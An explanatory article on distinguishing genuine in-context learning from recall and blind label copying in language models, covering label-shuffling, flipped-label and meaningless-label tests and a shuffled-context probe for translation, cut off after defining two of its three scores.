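# How to tell in-context learning from blind copying of labels in language models

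## Five ways a model can reach its answer

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a given text, called the prompt or context, continues. In-context learning is its ability to carry out a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. The weights store what the model keeps from its training data, and in ordinary use they stay the same from one request to the next. The knowledge behind a correct answer may therefore come from the weights, the context, or both.

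A prompt of this kind contains a few labelled examples, each an input together with its output, and then a query, which is a new input with the output missing. Many papers call the examples demonstrations. The output in an example is its label, and it can be the name of a class, such as "billing", or free text, such as the German translation of an English sentence. A shop that sorts messages from its customers might use this prompt:

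```
You charged my card twice this month. -> billing
These shoes are too small and I want to send them back. -> returns
My parcel was due on Monday and it has not arrived. -> delivery
The package I expected on Monday still isn't here. ->
```

The fourth line is the query. It paraphrases the third message, so that message is a near-duplicate example. The right answer is "delivery", and at least five procedures produce it.

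### What the output depends on

The examples are the pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and (x₃, y₃), and the query is x. The probability w(y) is what the model assigns to y as the answer to x using only its weights, with no examples in the prompt. The function sim(x, xᵢ) measures how similar the query is to the input of example i.

| Strategy | What the output depends on | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Recall from weights | The query and what training stored | the y with the highest w(y) |
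| Label-constrained recall | The query, what training stored, and which labels appear in the prompt | the yᵢ with the highest w(yᵢ) |
| Blind copying of the last label | The label in last place | y₃ |
| Matched copying | Which input most resembles the query, and that example's label | the yᵢ with the highest sim(x, xᵢ) |
| Rule use | The query and a mapping r that the model infers from the prompt or reads in it | r(x) |

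Recall from weights, also called in-weights learning, requires a model that has already learned this shop's categories, perhaps because the shop fine-tuned it (trained it further) on several years of sorted messages. Such a model outputs "delivery" even with all three examples deleted. A general-purpose model can interpret the message, but without the examples it might output "shipping" or "late order", because nothing indicates which word the shop uses.

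In label-constrained recall, the model takes only the list of possible labels from the prompt, then uses what it learned in training to pick the one that best fits a missing package. Swapping the three labels around would not change the output, so it doesn't matter that "delivery" appears beside a message about a parcel. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a nearly pure case of this, called context-constrained in-weights learning. The researchers trained very small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on labeled images of handwritten characters. In one test, the prompt contained the right label but paired it with an unrelated character. The trained networks still chose that label 98.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two labels in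 the prompt. When the right label was missing from the prompt, they barely beat chance.

Those are toy networks, but a similar division of labour exists in language models. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) distinguishes two types of attention head, the components that move information between positions in a prompt. Some heads attend mostly to the examples' labels and help the model recognise which labels are possible. Others attend mostly to the query and help the model choose among those labels.

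Blind copying means repeating a label from the prompt whether or not its input resembles the query. The simplest version repeats the last label, and in the shop's prompt this yields "delivery" only because of the order of the lines. If the delivery example were moved to the top, the same procedure would yield "returns". Models favor the last label commonly enough that *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) tracks this as a routine diagnostic. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) found a group of about two dozen attention heads that suppress the most recent label. When those heads are switched off, the model favors that label.

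In matched copying, the model also repeats a label, but it picks the one from the example that best matches the query. The third message and the query are both about something that should have come on Monday, so the model copies the third label. It doesn't need to know what "delivery" means, and the method would work just as well if the shop's labels were nonsense words.

Under rule use, the model infers a rule from the examples, such as "name the department that has to fix the problem", or reads one stated in the prompt, and then applies it to the query. The shop's prompt can't distinguish rule use from copying, because the third example already supplies the answer. *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* (Ali, Wolf and Titov, 2024) gives a prompt that can. It pairs "New York" with 2 and "Lyon" with 1, and then asks for "Florida". The numbers count vowels, so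 the answer is 3, which the model can't copy because no example has that label.

Whether an answer counts as matched copying depends on how similarity is measured. *Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026) describes a fine-tuned model that had to translate a sentence about the Iraq Study Group into Tamil. It returned, word for word, the Tamil for a sentence about a riot at Abu Ghraib prison, which was one of the examples in its prompt. The two English sentences share little beyond the word "Iraq". Malu and colleagues count this as blind copying, which seems right if similarity means similarity of meaning. Someone who measured similarity by shared rare words could call it matched copying, done badly. A tester therefore has to choose the measure of similarity before looking at the outputs.

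### Why accuracy cannot separate them

On the shop's prompt, all five strategies give the right answer. A larger test set would reveal a model that only repeats the last label, because with three equally common labels and the examples in random order, it would be right about a third of the time. But accuracy can't always separate models that use different strategies, especially since one model can mix several. Suppose a model copies the matching label on 70% of queries, always correctly, and repeats the last label on the other 30%. Its accuracy is 0.7 + 0.3 × ⅓, or 80%. A second model that never uses the examples but still labels four out of five messages correctly also scores 80%. The two would behave very differently if the examples changed.

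If the software that builds the prompt always puts the closest example last, blind copying of the last label and matched copying give identical outputs on every query, so testing more queries can't distinguish them.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, describe the same problem in the annotation of political texts. A model may rely on a category's name, its written definition or labelled examples, and normally all of these point to the same answer. Their results also show that accuracy can rise for reasons other than closer adherence to the definitions. Fine-tuning on human-labelled texts improved ordinary scores. But when they attached the definitions to different labels to test whether the model followed the definitions it was given, fine-tuning had reliably increased adherence in only one of six combinations of model and dataset, by about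 two percentage points.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) conclude in *From Copying to Composition* that a diagnostic needs prompts on which different uses of the context would lead to different answers, because a correct answer shows that the context was useful but not how the model used it.

### The dispute over the word "copying"

Papers differ on what to call matched copying and on whether it is a fault.

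Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Z-ICL*, use the term "the copying effect" for cases where a model's prediction follows the label of an example very similar to the query, whatever that label is. This was a problem for their method, which builds prompts without labelled data by collecting sentences that resemble the query and giving them random labels. A model that copies the label of the closest sentence is therefore copying a random label. To weaken the effect, they chose sentences less similar to the query and replaced the labels with synonyms.

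Malu and colleagues count the same behaviour as proper in-context learning. Their examples carry correct labels, often in the form of user feedback, and they want the model to find the relevant example and reuse its label. They reserve "blind copying" for a model that repeats a label regardless of how similar the inputs are, and their probes penalise only that. They describe true in-context learning as copying too, but copying in which "similarity between the x-s determines which y-s are copied". In the models Gao and Gao analysed, the network compares the class of the query with the classes of the earlier sentences and copies the matching label, and they also call this in-context learning.

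Yang and colleagues also treat copying as the behaviour to avoid, but they contrast it with composing an answer from definitions in the prompt. In their task, which uses made-up words, copying means reusing part of the closest example. That example is deliberately wrong in one place, so a model that relies on it fails.

Ali and colleagues define "copying bias" differently, as a wrong answer that matches one of the labels in the prompt. This works well for counting vowels, where there are more possible answers than the prompt shows. It works poorly for the shop example. "Delivery" is correct, so it could never count as a copy, even if the model had only repeated the last line. And because the prompt contains all three of the shop's labels, every wrong choice among them would count as a copy, including one that came from misreading the message.

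Much of this disagreement comes from the prompts each group worked with. Matched copying works only when the closest example has the right label for the query, so its success depends on the prompt and tells us little about what the model is doing. It is best to specify which kind of copying is meant.

It makes more sense to ask first whether the output depends on how the query relates to the examples. It does only under matched copying and rule use. Under recall from weights and label-constrained recall, the output depends on the query but not on how similar the query is to any particular example. Under blind copying, the output doesn't depend on the query at all.

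It is harder to tell whether a model that passes is matching examples or using a rule. The message "The driver left my order out in the rain" shares almost no words with the third example, so a model that compared wording might miss the connection. A model that compares topics, or classes as in Gao and Gao's account, would still find the delivery example and copy its label, and a model with a rule would give the same output. As the similarity being compared becomes more abstract, matched copying and rule use converge on the same answer for every query whose label is already in the prompt. Only a query whose answer no example supplies, like "Florida", can distinguish them.

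### What is at stake when examples update a deployed model

The distinction matters in practice because many organisations do not retrain the models they use. They keep a store of labelled examples, and for each query their software retrieves the most similar ones and places them in the prompt. In *Classification with Claude*, Doyle (2024) builds such a system for insurance tickets, with 68 labelled tickets in the store and the five most similar in each prompt. *Ticket routing*, a customer guide from the AI company Anthropic, recommends the approach when messages vary a lot and reports that it has raised accuracy from 71% to 93%. Staff update the system by adding examples. According to Malu and colleagues, new labelled pairs should improve answers to similar inputs without further training, and answers to inputs with no similar example should be no worse than under ordinary fine-tuning.

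Suppose the shop creates a new queue called "tracing" for late parcels, and staff add a late-parcel message with that label to the store. If the model relies on recall from weights, it keeps sending late-parcel messages to "delivery". Under label-constrained recall, the model can choose "tracing", but "delivery" may also be available and may well seem the better fit. Blind copying does more damage, because the model can now label messages about refunds "tracing". The correction works as intended only under matched copying or rule use. The shop could not have predicted these failures from the model's accuracy on last year's messages.

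Whether the model uses matched copying or a rule also matters here, though less urgently. With matched copying, a correction affects only messages that resemble the new example, and one wrong label in the store will be repeated on every similar message. Operators can reduce that risk by checking labels before adding them. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a content-moderation system that collects new cases from its own logs and adds a batch to its library only when a sample of the labels reaches 95% agreement.

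Some systems store written rules instead of examples, and these need a model that can apply a rule. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) turned corrections from failed customer-service conversations into short written rules that the model could look up in later conversations. On simulated banking tasks, this raised one model's success rate to 2.6 times its baseline without changing its weights. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system they tested.

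## Changing the labels in classification prompts

The shop's original prompt cannot separate the strategies, because its closest example carries the right label and also stands last. A tester can fix both problems by re-pairing the labels with the messages and changing the order:

```
You charged my card twice this month. -> delivery
My parcel was due on Monday and it has not arrived. -> returns
These shoes are too small and I want to send them back. -> billing
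The package I expected on Monday still isn't here. ->
```

A model that relies on what it learned about late parcels in training now outputs "delivery". A model that copies from the closest example outputs "returns", and a model that repeats the last label outputs "billing". Each label appears once, so a bias toward the most common label can't explain any of these answers.

One prompt is still not enough, because "Delivery" is also the first label, so a model that always repeated the first label would also appear to be recalling. The tester should run the same pairs in all six possible orders. The answer stays the same if the model is recalling or doing matched copying, but changes with the order if the model is copying from a fixed position.

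Some strategies still give the same answer. Both forms of recall give "delivery", but if the tester deletes the example with that label, only unconstrained recall can still produce it. Rule use can give "returns", as matched copying does, because the new pairs follow their own rule, which assigns messages about late parcels to "returns".

Researchers have mostly changed labels in four ways. The table gives the accuracy an idealised model would reach on a task with two equally common classes. The figures apply if the model's stored knowledge is perfect, some example always resembles the query, and the tester compares only the two labels in use. An answer counts as right if it gives the query's true class, except in the row for meaningless words, where it must follow the examples.

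| Labels in the prompt | Recall (either form) | Copying the last label | Matched copying | Rule use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Random | 100% | 50% | 50% | about 50% |
| Flipped (each class has the other's label) | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Meaningless new words | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct, except on the closest example | 100% | about 50% | 0% | near 100% |

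Real models mix strategies, so their scores fall between these values.

### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) started the modern argument with *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They tested six language models on 26 datasets, with 16 examples in each prompt, and replaced every label with a random choice from the task's possible labels. They used each model with both a direct method, which predicts the label from the input, and a channel method, which estimates how probable the input is given each label. Random labels lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks.

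To find out what the examples did contribute, they then used random English words as labels, so that the prompt no longer listed the possible answers. The direct method scored 5 to 16 points lower than it had with random labels from the proper list. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated text also lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Label-constrained recall would produce much the same pattern, since it depends on the list of labels but not on the pairing of inputs with labels.

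If shuffling the labels doesn't change a model's accuracy, this indicates that the model ignores how inputs and labels are paired, but not necessarily that it is copying. A model that recalls the answer has high accuracy before and after the shuffle, while one that repeats the last label stays at chance. A shuffle would disrupt matched copying, so an unchanged score is evidence against it.

When accuracy is near chance, the tester has to look at individual outputs. If the model copies the last label, its output changes whenever that label changes, even if average accuracy stays at 50%, whereas an output based on recall stays the same.

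Some random labels are also correct by chance. Suppose a prompt has four examples, two labeled A and two labeled B, and the tester shuffles the labels. The labels can be arranged in six ways. One leaves all four correct, four leave two correct, and one leaves none correct. The average number correct is (4 + 4 × 2 + 0) / 6 = 2, or half the labels, and one prompt in six doesn't change at all. With C equally common classes, shuffling the labels or drawing them at random leaves about one in C correct. In a two-class task with 16 examples, about eight keep the right label.

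Shuffling can leave some examples with their correct labels. A tester who assumes that every label in a shuffled prompt is wrong will count many answers copied from the closest example as recall. The simplest fix is to record which labels changed and score only the queries whose closest example now has a wrong label.

The tester could instead make every label wrong. With two classes, this flips the mapping, which is a consistent rule that a model could learn. With three or more classes, the wrong labels can either follow a fixed rotation, as in the shop's prompt, or vary from one example to the next so that the model has no consistent rule to learn.

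Min and colleagues tested prompts in which every label was wrong. In multiple choice, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters (weights), kept 97% of the improvement that correct examples had brought. In classification it lost nearly 10 points. MetaICL, a smaller model that had received extra training on prompts with labelled examples, kept 92% of the improvement in classification and all of it in multiple choice. Random labels lowered its score by less than one point. The extra training had apparently made MetaICL more likely to ignore which label went with which input, which weakens the hope that this kind of training will teach a model to use its examples.

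The averages also hide a wide spread. On one dataset of financial news, random labels cost GPT-J nearly 14 points.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the experiment on nine tasks with the Llama and Falcon families of open models, and came to the opposite conclusion. The main difference was that they also measured log likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Accuracy depends only on which label the model ranks first. If the probability of the correct label falls from 0.95 to 0.60 in a two-class task, accuracy doesn't change, but the log likelihood drops from about −0.05 to −0.51. When a model did better than guessing with correct labels in the prompt, random labels almost always lowered its log likelihood. On movie reviews, Falcon-40B, with 40 billion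 parameters, was the only Falcon model that lost much accuracy, although the others' probabilities were also worse than with correct labels. The Llama models lost accuracy more often, and sometimes did little better than guessing.

Kossen and colleagues suggest other reasons why the earlier experiment found such a small effect. It used at most 16 examples, and the effect grows as the prompt gets longer. It included only one model above 20 billion parameters, and the effect is stronger in larger models. Some of its models may also have been close to guessing already, so random labels could hardly lower their accuracy. Min and colleagues had noted that several direct set-ups were no better than guessing on many datasets.

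The two sets of results are compatible because the pairing affects a model's probabilities, often without changing its first choice. The size of the effect also depends heavily on the task. For the largest Llama-2 model, random labels lowered the average log likelihood by 0.80 on news topics and by only 0.04 on a paraphrase task.

In *When Demonstrations Fail*, Piao, Liao and colleagues (2026) shuffled the labels in the examples given to two language models that take audio as input. Both models recognized emotions, which had four possible labels, about as well as before. Only one got worse at recognizing the speaker's gender, which had two, and only when given many examples. Both got noticeably worse at transcribing speech, where the output is free text. The researchers conclude that the models use examples mainly to learn the possible labels and the format.

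The classification half of that evidence is weak, because the labels were balanced and a shuffle would leave about half the gender labels and a quarter of the emotion labels correct. A second experiment supports the conclusion better. Blocking the models' attention to the example labels reduced accuracy on both classification tasks to nearly zero, far below guessing, so the models had probably stopped producing valid labels. Blocking attention to the example sounds reduced accuracy less, except for gender recognition in one model.

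### Flipped labels

Unlike random labels, flipped labels contain a consistent mapping that a model can learn from the examples. Every positive review is labeled "negative" and every negative review "positive", so the tester can see whether the model follows the examples or its stored knowledge.

Wei and colleagues (2023) tested how models respond to flipped labels in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (summarised under the same title by Wei and Zhou, 2023). They gave models 16 examples per class and flipped a growing share of the labels, but scored answers against the original labels. Accuracy below 50% therefore means that a model is following the examples more often than its stored knowledge. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with no labels flipped to 22.5% with all of them flipped. Small models' accuracy barely changed, and accuracy in the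 original GPT-3 family fell to about chance but not below it.

A score near 50% is hard to interpret because several behaviors can produce it. If a model follows the flipped examples on a share p of queries and recalls the correct answer on the rest, its accuracy is 1 − p, so an even mix gives 50%. Copying the last label or guessing also gives 50%. To distinguish last-label copying from a mix of recall and matched copying, the tester can keep the query and the mapping fixed and change only the order of the examples. A model that copies the last label will change its answer when the last label changes, while the answer of a model that mixes recall and matched copying mostly shouldn't change.

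The Google team concluded that only large models can override their stored knowledge. Kossen and colleagues dispute both parts of this claim. In their tests, smaller models also moved towards flipped labels, and large models never fully overcame their earlier preference. Accuracy on the flipped labels rose well above guessing, but the models remained less certain than with normal labels, and this gap levelled off instead of closing as the prompt filled with examples. Instructions that described the flip helped only at first.

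Part of this dispute is about what "override" means. On most queries, text-davinci-002 overrode its old preference in the sense that its first choice followed the examples. A stricter sense requires that the old preference no longer affect the probabilities at all, and Kossen and colleagues have good evidence that it still did in the models they tested.

They also found that position matters. When the labels switched from normal to flipped partway through a prompt, or the other way round, the model's predictions leaned towards the mapping nearer the query, even once it had seen equal numbers of each. A tester who flips only some of the labels should therefore spread the flipped examples through the prompt.

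*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) revives the claim that small models can't follow flipped labels, after testing eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Its main measure, the "semantic override rate", is zero for every model and task, but by definition it would be zero for any model. The rate counts only outputs that match both the true label and the flipped label, which no output can do when the two labels differ.

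The accuracy figures in the same work are more useful, and for some models they support the opposite conclusion. With eight flipped examples, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 37.4% on movie reviews, down from 90.5% with no examples. Because there were only two labels and Krishna Kumar excluded unrecognisable outputs, this means about 63% of the counted answers followed the flip. With a single flipped example, the model still scored 78.5%. Gemma-3-4B scored 81.6% even with eight, so it mostly kept to its stored knowledge. However, every prompt also included an instruction to classify the review's sentiment, and a model that kept to the usual meanings may simply have been following that instruction.

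Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, tested models of about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, some of which use designs other than the transformer. Contrary to what Min and colleagues found, performance varied clearly with the share of correct labels in the examples. When they flipped the labels and scored the answers against the flipped mapping, every model did better with the examples than without them.

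A model can score higher against flipped labels when given examples, even if it hasn't learned the mapping from them. On a two-class task, a model that is right 70% of the time without examples scores only 30% against flipped labels. If examples led it to just repeat the last label, its score would rise to 50%, a gain of 20 points. Two of the models gained almost nothing from correct examples but did gain from flipped ones. Repeating labels would produce this pattern, but real learning could too. A gain is convincing evidence of learning once it takes the score above chance.

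### Labels with no meaning

Flipped labels contradict the model's stored knowledge, so a model can fail the test because it can't use the examples or because its stored knowledge is too strong. Meaningless labels remove much of this ambiguity. The tester replaces "negative" and "positive" with words such as "foo" and "bar", which on their own give no clue about which label fits.

In the Google study, replacing the labels with meaningless ones hurt small models much more than large ones. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the versions of Google's PaLM model with 8 and 62 billion parameters scored about as well as guessing, while the version with 540 billion scored well above that. Instruction tuning, or extra training on tasks phrased as instructions, raised the smallest PaLM model's score with meaningless labels by 9.6%, but it made models less likely to follow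 flipped labels. With flipped labels, no instruction-tuned PaLM model scored below chance, while an untuned one went as low as 31%. Wei and colleagues take this to mean that instruction tuning improves the ability to learn a mapping but strengthens stored associations even more. Testing an instruction-tuned model with flipped labels alone could therefore easily underestimate how well it can use examples.

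New labels may have associations of their own, so both ways of assigning them to the classes are worth testing. Kossen and colleagues used the letters A and B, first with A for negative reviews and then with A for positive ones. The models learned both assignments about equally well, more slowly than the normal labels and faster than the flipped ones.

*Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotion online, had more mixed results. In one setting, flipped and meaningless labels did badly with few examples but matched or slightly passed the original labels with more. In another, examples with meaningless labels worked better than no examples but never matched the original labels. A low score with a few meaningless labels may therefore mean only that the prompt had too few examples.

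Stored knowledge can still help with this test. A model may already be able to sort reviews into good and bad, and then it only has to learn which new word belongs to which group. Kossen and colleagues removed that help as well by asking models to identify who wrote each message in a private conversation between two members of the team. The models could not have learned those two people's writing styles in training. All but one did better than guessing, so those models must have learned something from the pairing of messages with writers.

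### A wrong label on the closest example

All these changes affect the whole prompt. A tester can check for matched copying more directly by adding an example that is almost identical to the query but has the wrong label.

Using a dataset of customer reviews, Lyu and colleagues included an exact copy of the query, with a label, in the prompt. GPT-J gave the copy's label 90.8% of the time when that label was correct and 73.9% of the time when it was wrong. For GPT-NeoX, a larger open model, the figures were 94.2% and 81.7%.

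The figure for wrong labels is the informative one, because a model that followed a correct label may simply have known the answer. A simple model combines the two. Suppose GPT-J copies the planted label on a share c of queries, and on the rest answers from other sources and is right with probability a. Then:

- with a correct planted label, it gives that label with probability c + (1 − c)a = 0.908
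- with a wrong planted label, it gives that label with probability c + (1 − c)(1 − a) = 0.739

Adding the two equations gives 1 + c = 1.647, so c is about 65% and a is about 74%. For GPT-NeoX, both are about 76%. These estimates are rough because they assume that the planted label has no influence on the queries where the model doesn't copy it. But 74% is close to the 73.2% that GPT-J scored on the same dataset with no examples, which is some support for the split.

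The work also includes a small illustration with three examples and a query, which is a review of a player that isn't worth its price. The second example is a very similar review, and the model answers with whichever label that example has, "great" or "terrible". The last label is "terrible" both times, so last-label copying can't explain the change. But switching the second label also switches which label is more common in the prompt, so a model that repeated the most common label would give the same two answers. A better version would also change another label in the opposite direction, so that the count of each label stays the same.

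Lyu and colleagues' results also help explain why random labels did so little harm in the earlier work. Min and colleagues picked their examples at random, so few would have closely resembled the query, and the model had little chance to copy labels from similar examples. When Lyu and colleagues chose the examples nearest to the query instead, random labels hurt performance far more. Their Z-ICL method gives random labels to similar sentences, with safeguards against copying. Without those safeguards, GPT-J scored 62.1% on the customer reviews, worse than with no examples, while with randomly chosen sentences and random labels it scored 77.8%. Whether labels matter therefore depends partly on how the prompt's examples were chosen. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* includes experiments that change the labels of examples retrieved for their similarity to the query.

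An exact copy is an extreme case, because a model can find it by matching words. A paraphrase, like the late-parcel message in the shop's prompt, is a better test of whether the model compares meanings.

### Four tests on one network

Singh and colleagues combined several of these changes to follow their small handwriting network through training. Each training prompt had two labelled pictures of characters, followed by a third picture as the query. One example always showed the same character as the query, and each character kept the same label throughout training. The network could therefore succeed either by copying the label of the matching example or by memorising the labels of 12,800 characters.

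The researchers wrote four kinds of test prompt:

- ICL, for in-context learning, replaces the usual labels with 0 and 1, so memorised labels are useless.
- IWL, for in-weights learning, leaves out both the query's character and its label, so only memory can help.
- CIWL, for context-constrained in-weights learning, is the test from the previous section, with the right label beside an unrelated character.
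- Flip shows the query's character but swaps the two memorised labels. An answer counts as right if it follows the prompt.

For every test except IWL, they considered only the two labels in the prompt, which puts chance at 0.5. For IWL, chance is 1 in 12,800, or about 0.008%. The definitions imply these scores for a network that uses one strategy perfectly:

| Test | Matched copying | Label-constrained recall | Recall from weights | Copying the last label |
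|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| IWL | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| CIWL | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Flip | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

No single test is enough. When the Flip score is 0, the IWL test is still needed to determine which form of recall the network uses. A Flip score of 0.5 could come from copying the last label or from an even balance between matched copying and recall. The ICL and CIWL scores distinguish these two cases, because both are above chance in the balanced case but 0.5 with last-label copying.

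Early in training, the network relied mainly on matched copying, and the Flip score was high. Between about 3 million and 20 million training prompts, it could do both matched copying and label-constrained recall, and it gradually switched from the first to the second. Later the Flip score fell to 0 and the CIWL score rose close to 1, while the IWL score only reached about 0.08%. The switch would not have shown up in accuracy on ordinary training prompts.

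The researchers also worked out how the switch happened. The network had two layers of attention heads. Under both strategies, heads in the second layer copied a label from the prompt to the output, but the way they found the label changed. At first, heads in the first layer passed information from each picture to the label after it, so the second layer could look for the label whose picture matched the query. Later, the first-layer heads attended to the label itself, and the second layer picked the label that the query's character was paired with in training.

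To check this, the researchers took the second layer from the end of training and put it into earlier versions of the network. This hardly changed the network's behaviour, except at the very start of training. When they instead froze the first layer at some point in training, the network kept the strategy it had then. The same heads that copy labels also carried out recall, so finding them in a network doesn't show that it uses matched copying.

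The two strategies even helped each other. When the researchers reassigned the labels in every prompt, which made memorising useless, the network struggled to learn matched copying from scratch. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer from a network that had ended up with label-constrained recall.

The loss of matched copying could also be prevented. In the original training prompts, the matching example was usually a different drawing of the query's character. When the researchers used an exact copy of the query image instead, matched copying emerged and stayed. The same change worked in a 12-layer transformer, where the Flip score showed no sign of falling by the end of the run.

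## Shuffling examples when the answer is free text

The classification tests depend on a short list of labels that many examples share, which translation doesn't have. Suppose the shop also uses a language model to translate its customers' messages into German. Each message has its own translation, and the correct translation of a new message usually isn't in the prompt.

Most of the label changes don't make sense when the answer is free text. When the task is translating into German, for example, a tester can't flip the answers, because a sentence has no opposite. Replacing each German sentence with "foo" turns translation into a different task. Chance accuracy isn't a useful baseline either, because a model that picked German sentences at random would almost never be right.

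Random labels are hard to adapt to free text because the outputs must be wrong for their inputs but still typical of the task. Min and colleagues left text generation out of their experiments for this reason. They point to later work by Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh on maths prompts that include written-out reasoning. Pairing a problem with the reasoning from a different problem hurt performance significantly, while wrong equations did less harm than expected. The result of a "wrong label" test therefore depends on the kind of error introduced.

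Counting copies is also difficult. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* defines its copy rate as the share of predictions equal to the last label, which works for class names. But suppose an example contains "Liefern Sie nach Norwegen?" ("Do you ship to Norway?") and the model answers an unrelated message with "Liefern Sie auch nach Norwegen?" The model has copied the whole question and added one word, so a test for equality doesn't count it as a copy.

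Counting any shared words as copying is the opposite mistake. *Narrowing the Gap between Zero- and Few-shot Machine Translation by Matching Styles* (2023) compared translations that a model produced with and without examples. Those produced with examples shared many more three-word sequences with the examples' translations and generally scored better. The researchers attributed a good part of the improvement to vocabulary that the model took from the examples. A model that picks up the shop's preferred word for "refund" in this way is using its examples properly.

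### Earlier shuffles of translation prompts

Researchers who shuffled translation prompts before Malu and colleagues measured only how much worse the translations became. Raunak, Awadalla and Menezes (2023), in *Dissecting In-Context Learning of Translations in GPTs*, gave OpenAI's GPT models one, two, four or eight examples and randomly re-paired the sentences and translations. Shuffling had no effect with one example, since there was nothing to swap, and it worsened the translations more as the number of examples grew.

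They also scrambled the words inside sentences. When one GPT-3.5 model translated from English to German, scrambling the English side of the examples left the quality score about the same (35.2, compared with 34.2 without scrambling), but scrambling the German side cut it to 25.5. The examples apparently matter most as samples of good German, so a test of the pairing has to keep each German sentence intact, as swapping whole sentences does.

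Mismatched pairs did far more harm in *Multilingual Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2023), which tested XGLM, an open multilingual model with 7.5 billion parameters. The measure was BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a correct one. The score fell from 37.4 to 0 for German to English and from 19.9 to 0.4 for Chinese to English.

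A tester can't tell from a score of zero what the model wrote. It may have repeated the last translation in the prompt, followed the wrong translation paired with the most similar sentence, or produced nonsense. To find out, the tester needs a prompt in which these behaviours lead to different, known sentences, and a score based on comparing the output with the labels in the prompt.

### Building the shuffled context

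Malu and colleagues' test supplies both. It builds each prompt in four steps:

1. Take a query whose correct output is known.
2. Draw k − 1 labelled examples at random, where k is the number of examples the prompt will hold.
3. Write a paraphrase of the query, give it the query's correct output, and place it among the random examples. They call the result a one-similar context.
4. Re-pair inputs and outputs so that no input keeps its own output.

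Suppose the query is "My parcel has not arrived." and its correct translation is "Mein Paket ist nicht angekommen." With three examples, the prompt after step 3 might be:

```
The kettle leaks. -> Der Wasserkocher ist undicht.
The package I ordered still isn't here. -> Mein Paket ist nicht angekommen.
Do you ship to Norway? -> Liefern Sie nach Norwegen?
My parcel has not arrived. ->
```

After step 4 it becomes:

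```
The kettle leaks. -> Mein Paket ist nicht angekommen.
The package I ordered still isn't here. -> Liefern Sie nach Norwegen?
Do you ship to Norway? -> Der Wasserkocher ist undicht.
My parcel has not arrived. ->
```

Malu and colleagues use this arrangement as their illustration. The first input gets the query's correct output, the paraphrase gets the third example's output, and the third input gets the first example's.

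A random shuffle in step 4 can leave some inputs with their original outputs, as it can with class labels, so the tester has to reshuffle until every pair is separated. With three examples, only two of the six possible arrangements do this.

The five strategies would produce the following answers to the shuffled prompt:

| Strategy | Output |
|---|---|
| Recall from weights | The model's own translation, such as "Meine Sendung ist nicht angekommen." |
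| Label-constrained recall | "Mein Paket ist nicht angekommen." |
| Blind copying of the last label | "Der Wasserkocher ist undicht." |
| Matched copying | "Liefern Sie nach Norwegen?" |
| Rule use | Depends on the rule the model infers |

Label-constrained recall is an odd strategy for translation, because the correct sentence is rarely among the labels in the prompt, as it is here.

The shuffled pairs follow no sensible rule, so a model that looks for one could give different answers. It might infer from the languages alone that it should translate into German, and a tester couldn't distinguish the resulting normal translation from recall. It might also infer that the German should be unrelated to the input and write a new sentence about something else.

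Some strategies also produce the same answer under a single arrangement. In the first, a model that always copied the first label would give the correct translation, as would label-constrained recall. The only other arrangement that separates every pair puts "Liefern Sie nach Norwegen?" first, the kettle sentence beside the paraphrase, and the correct translation last. First-label copying then gives the question about Norway, and matched copying gives the kettle sentence. But label-constrained recall and last-label copying both give the correct translation, so the tester needs both arrangements.

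### The three scores

Malu and colleagues probe the model with three kinds of context, one of which is the shuffled context. In the formulas, x is the query and C is the context, the examples placed before the query. ŷ(C) is the model's most probable output given C, and ŷ(∅) is its most probable output with no examples. The function sim compares two inputs, and match compares two outputs. The original formulas call these functions K and sim, respectively. "Mean" is the average over all queries and over the contexts drawn for each query.

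The in-weights score measures how little the output changes when the tester adds random examples:

```
in-weights score = mean of match( ŷ(C), ŷ(∅) )
                   where C holds k random examples
```

Random examples seldom help with a particular query. If the output is the same with or without them, the model is relying on knowledge in its weights. The score compares the model's two outputs with each other and doesn't use the correct answer, so a model that gives the same bad translation both times also scores high.

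The in-context score uses the one-similar context before shuffling, when the paraphrase still has the correct output:

```
in-context score = mean of  Σⱼ sim(x, xⱼ) · match( ŷ(C), yⱼ )
                            ---------------------------------
                                     Σⱼ sim(x, xⱼ)
                   where C holds the paraphrase and k − 1 random examples
```

Here xⱼ is the input of example j, yⱼ is its label, and Σⱼ sums over all k examples. The formula compares the output with every label in the prompt and averages the results, giving more weight to labels whose inputs resemble the query. Dividing by the sum of the similarities between the inputs and the query makes the weights add up to 1.

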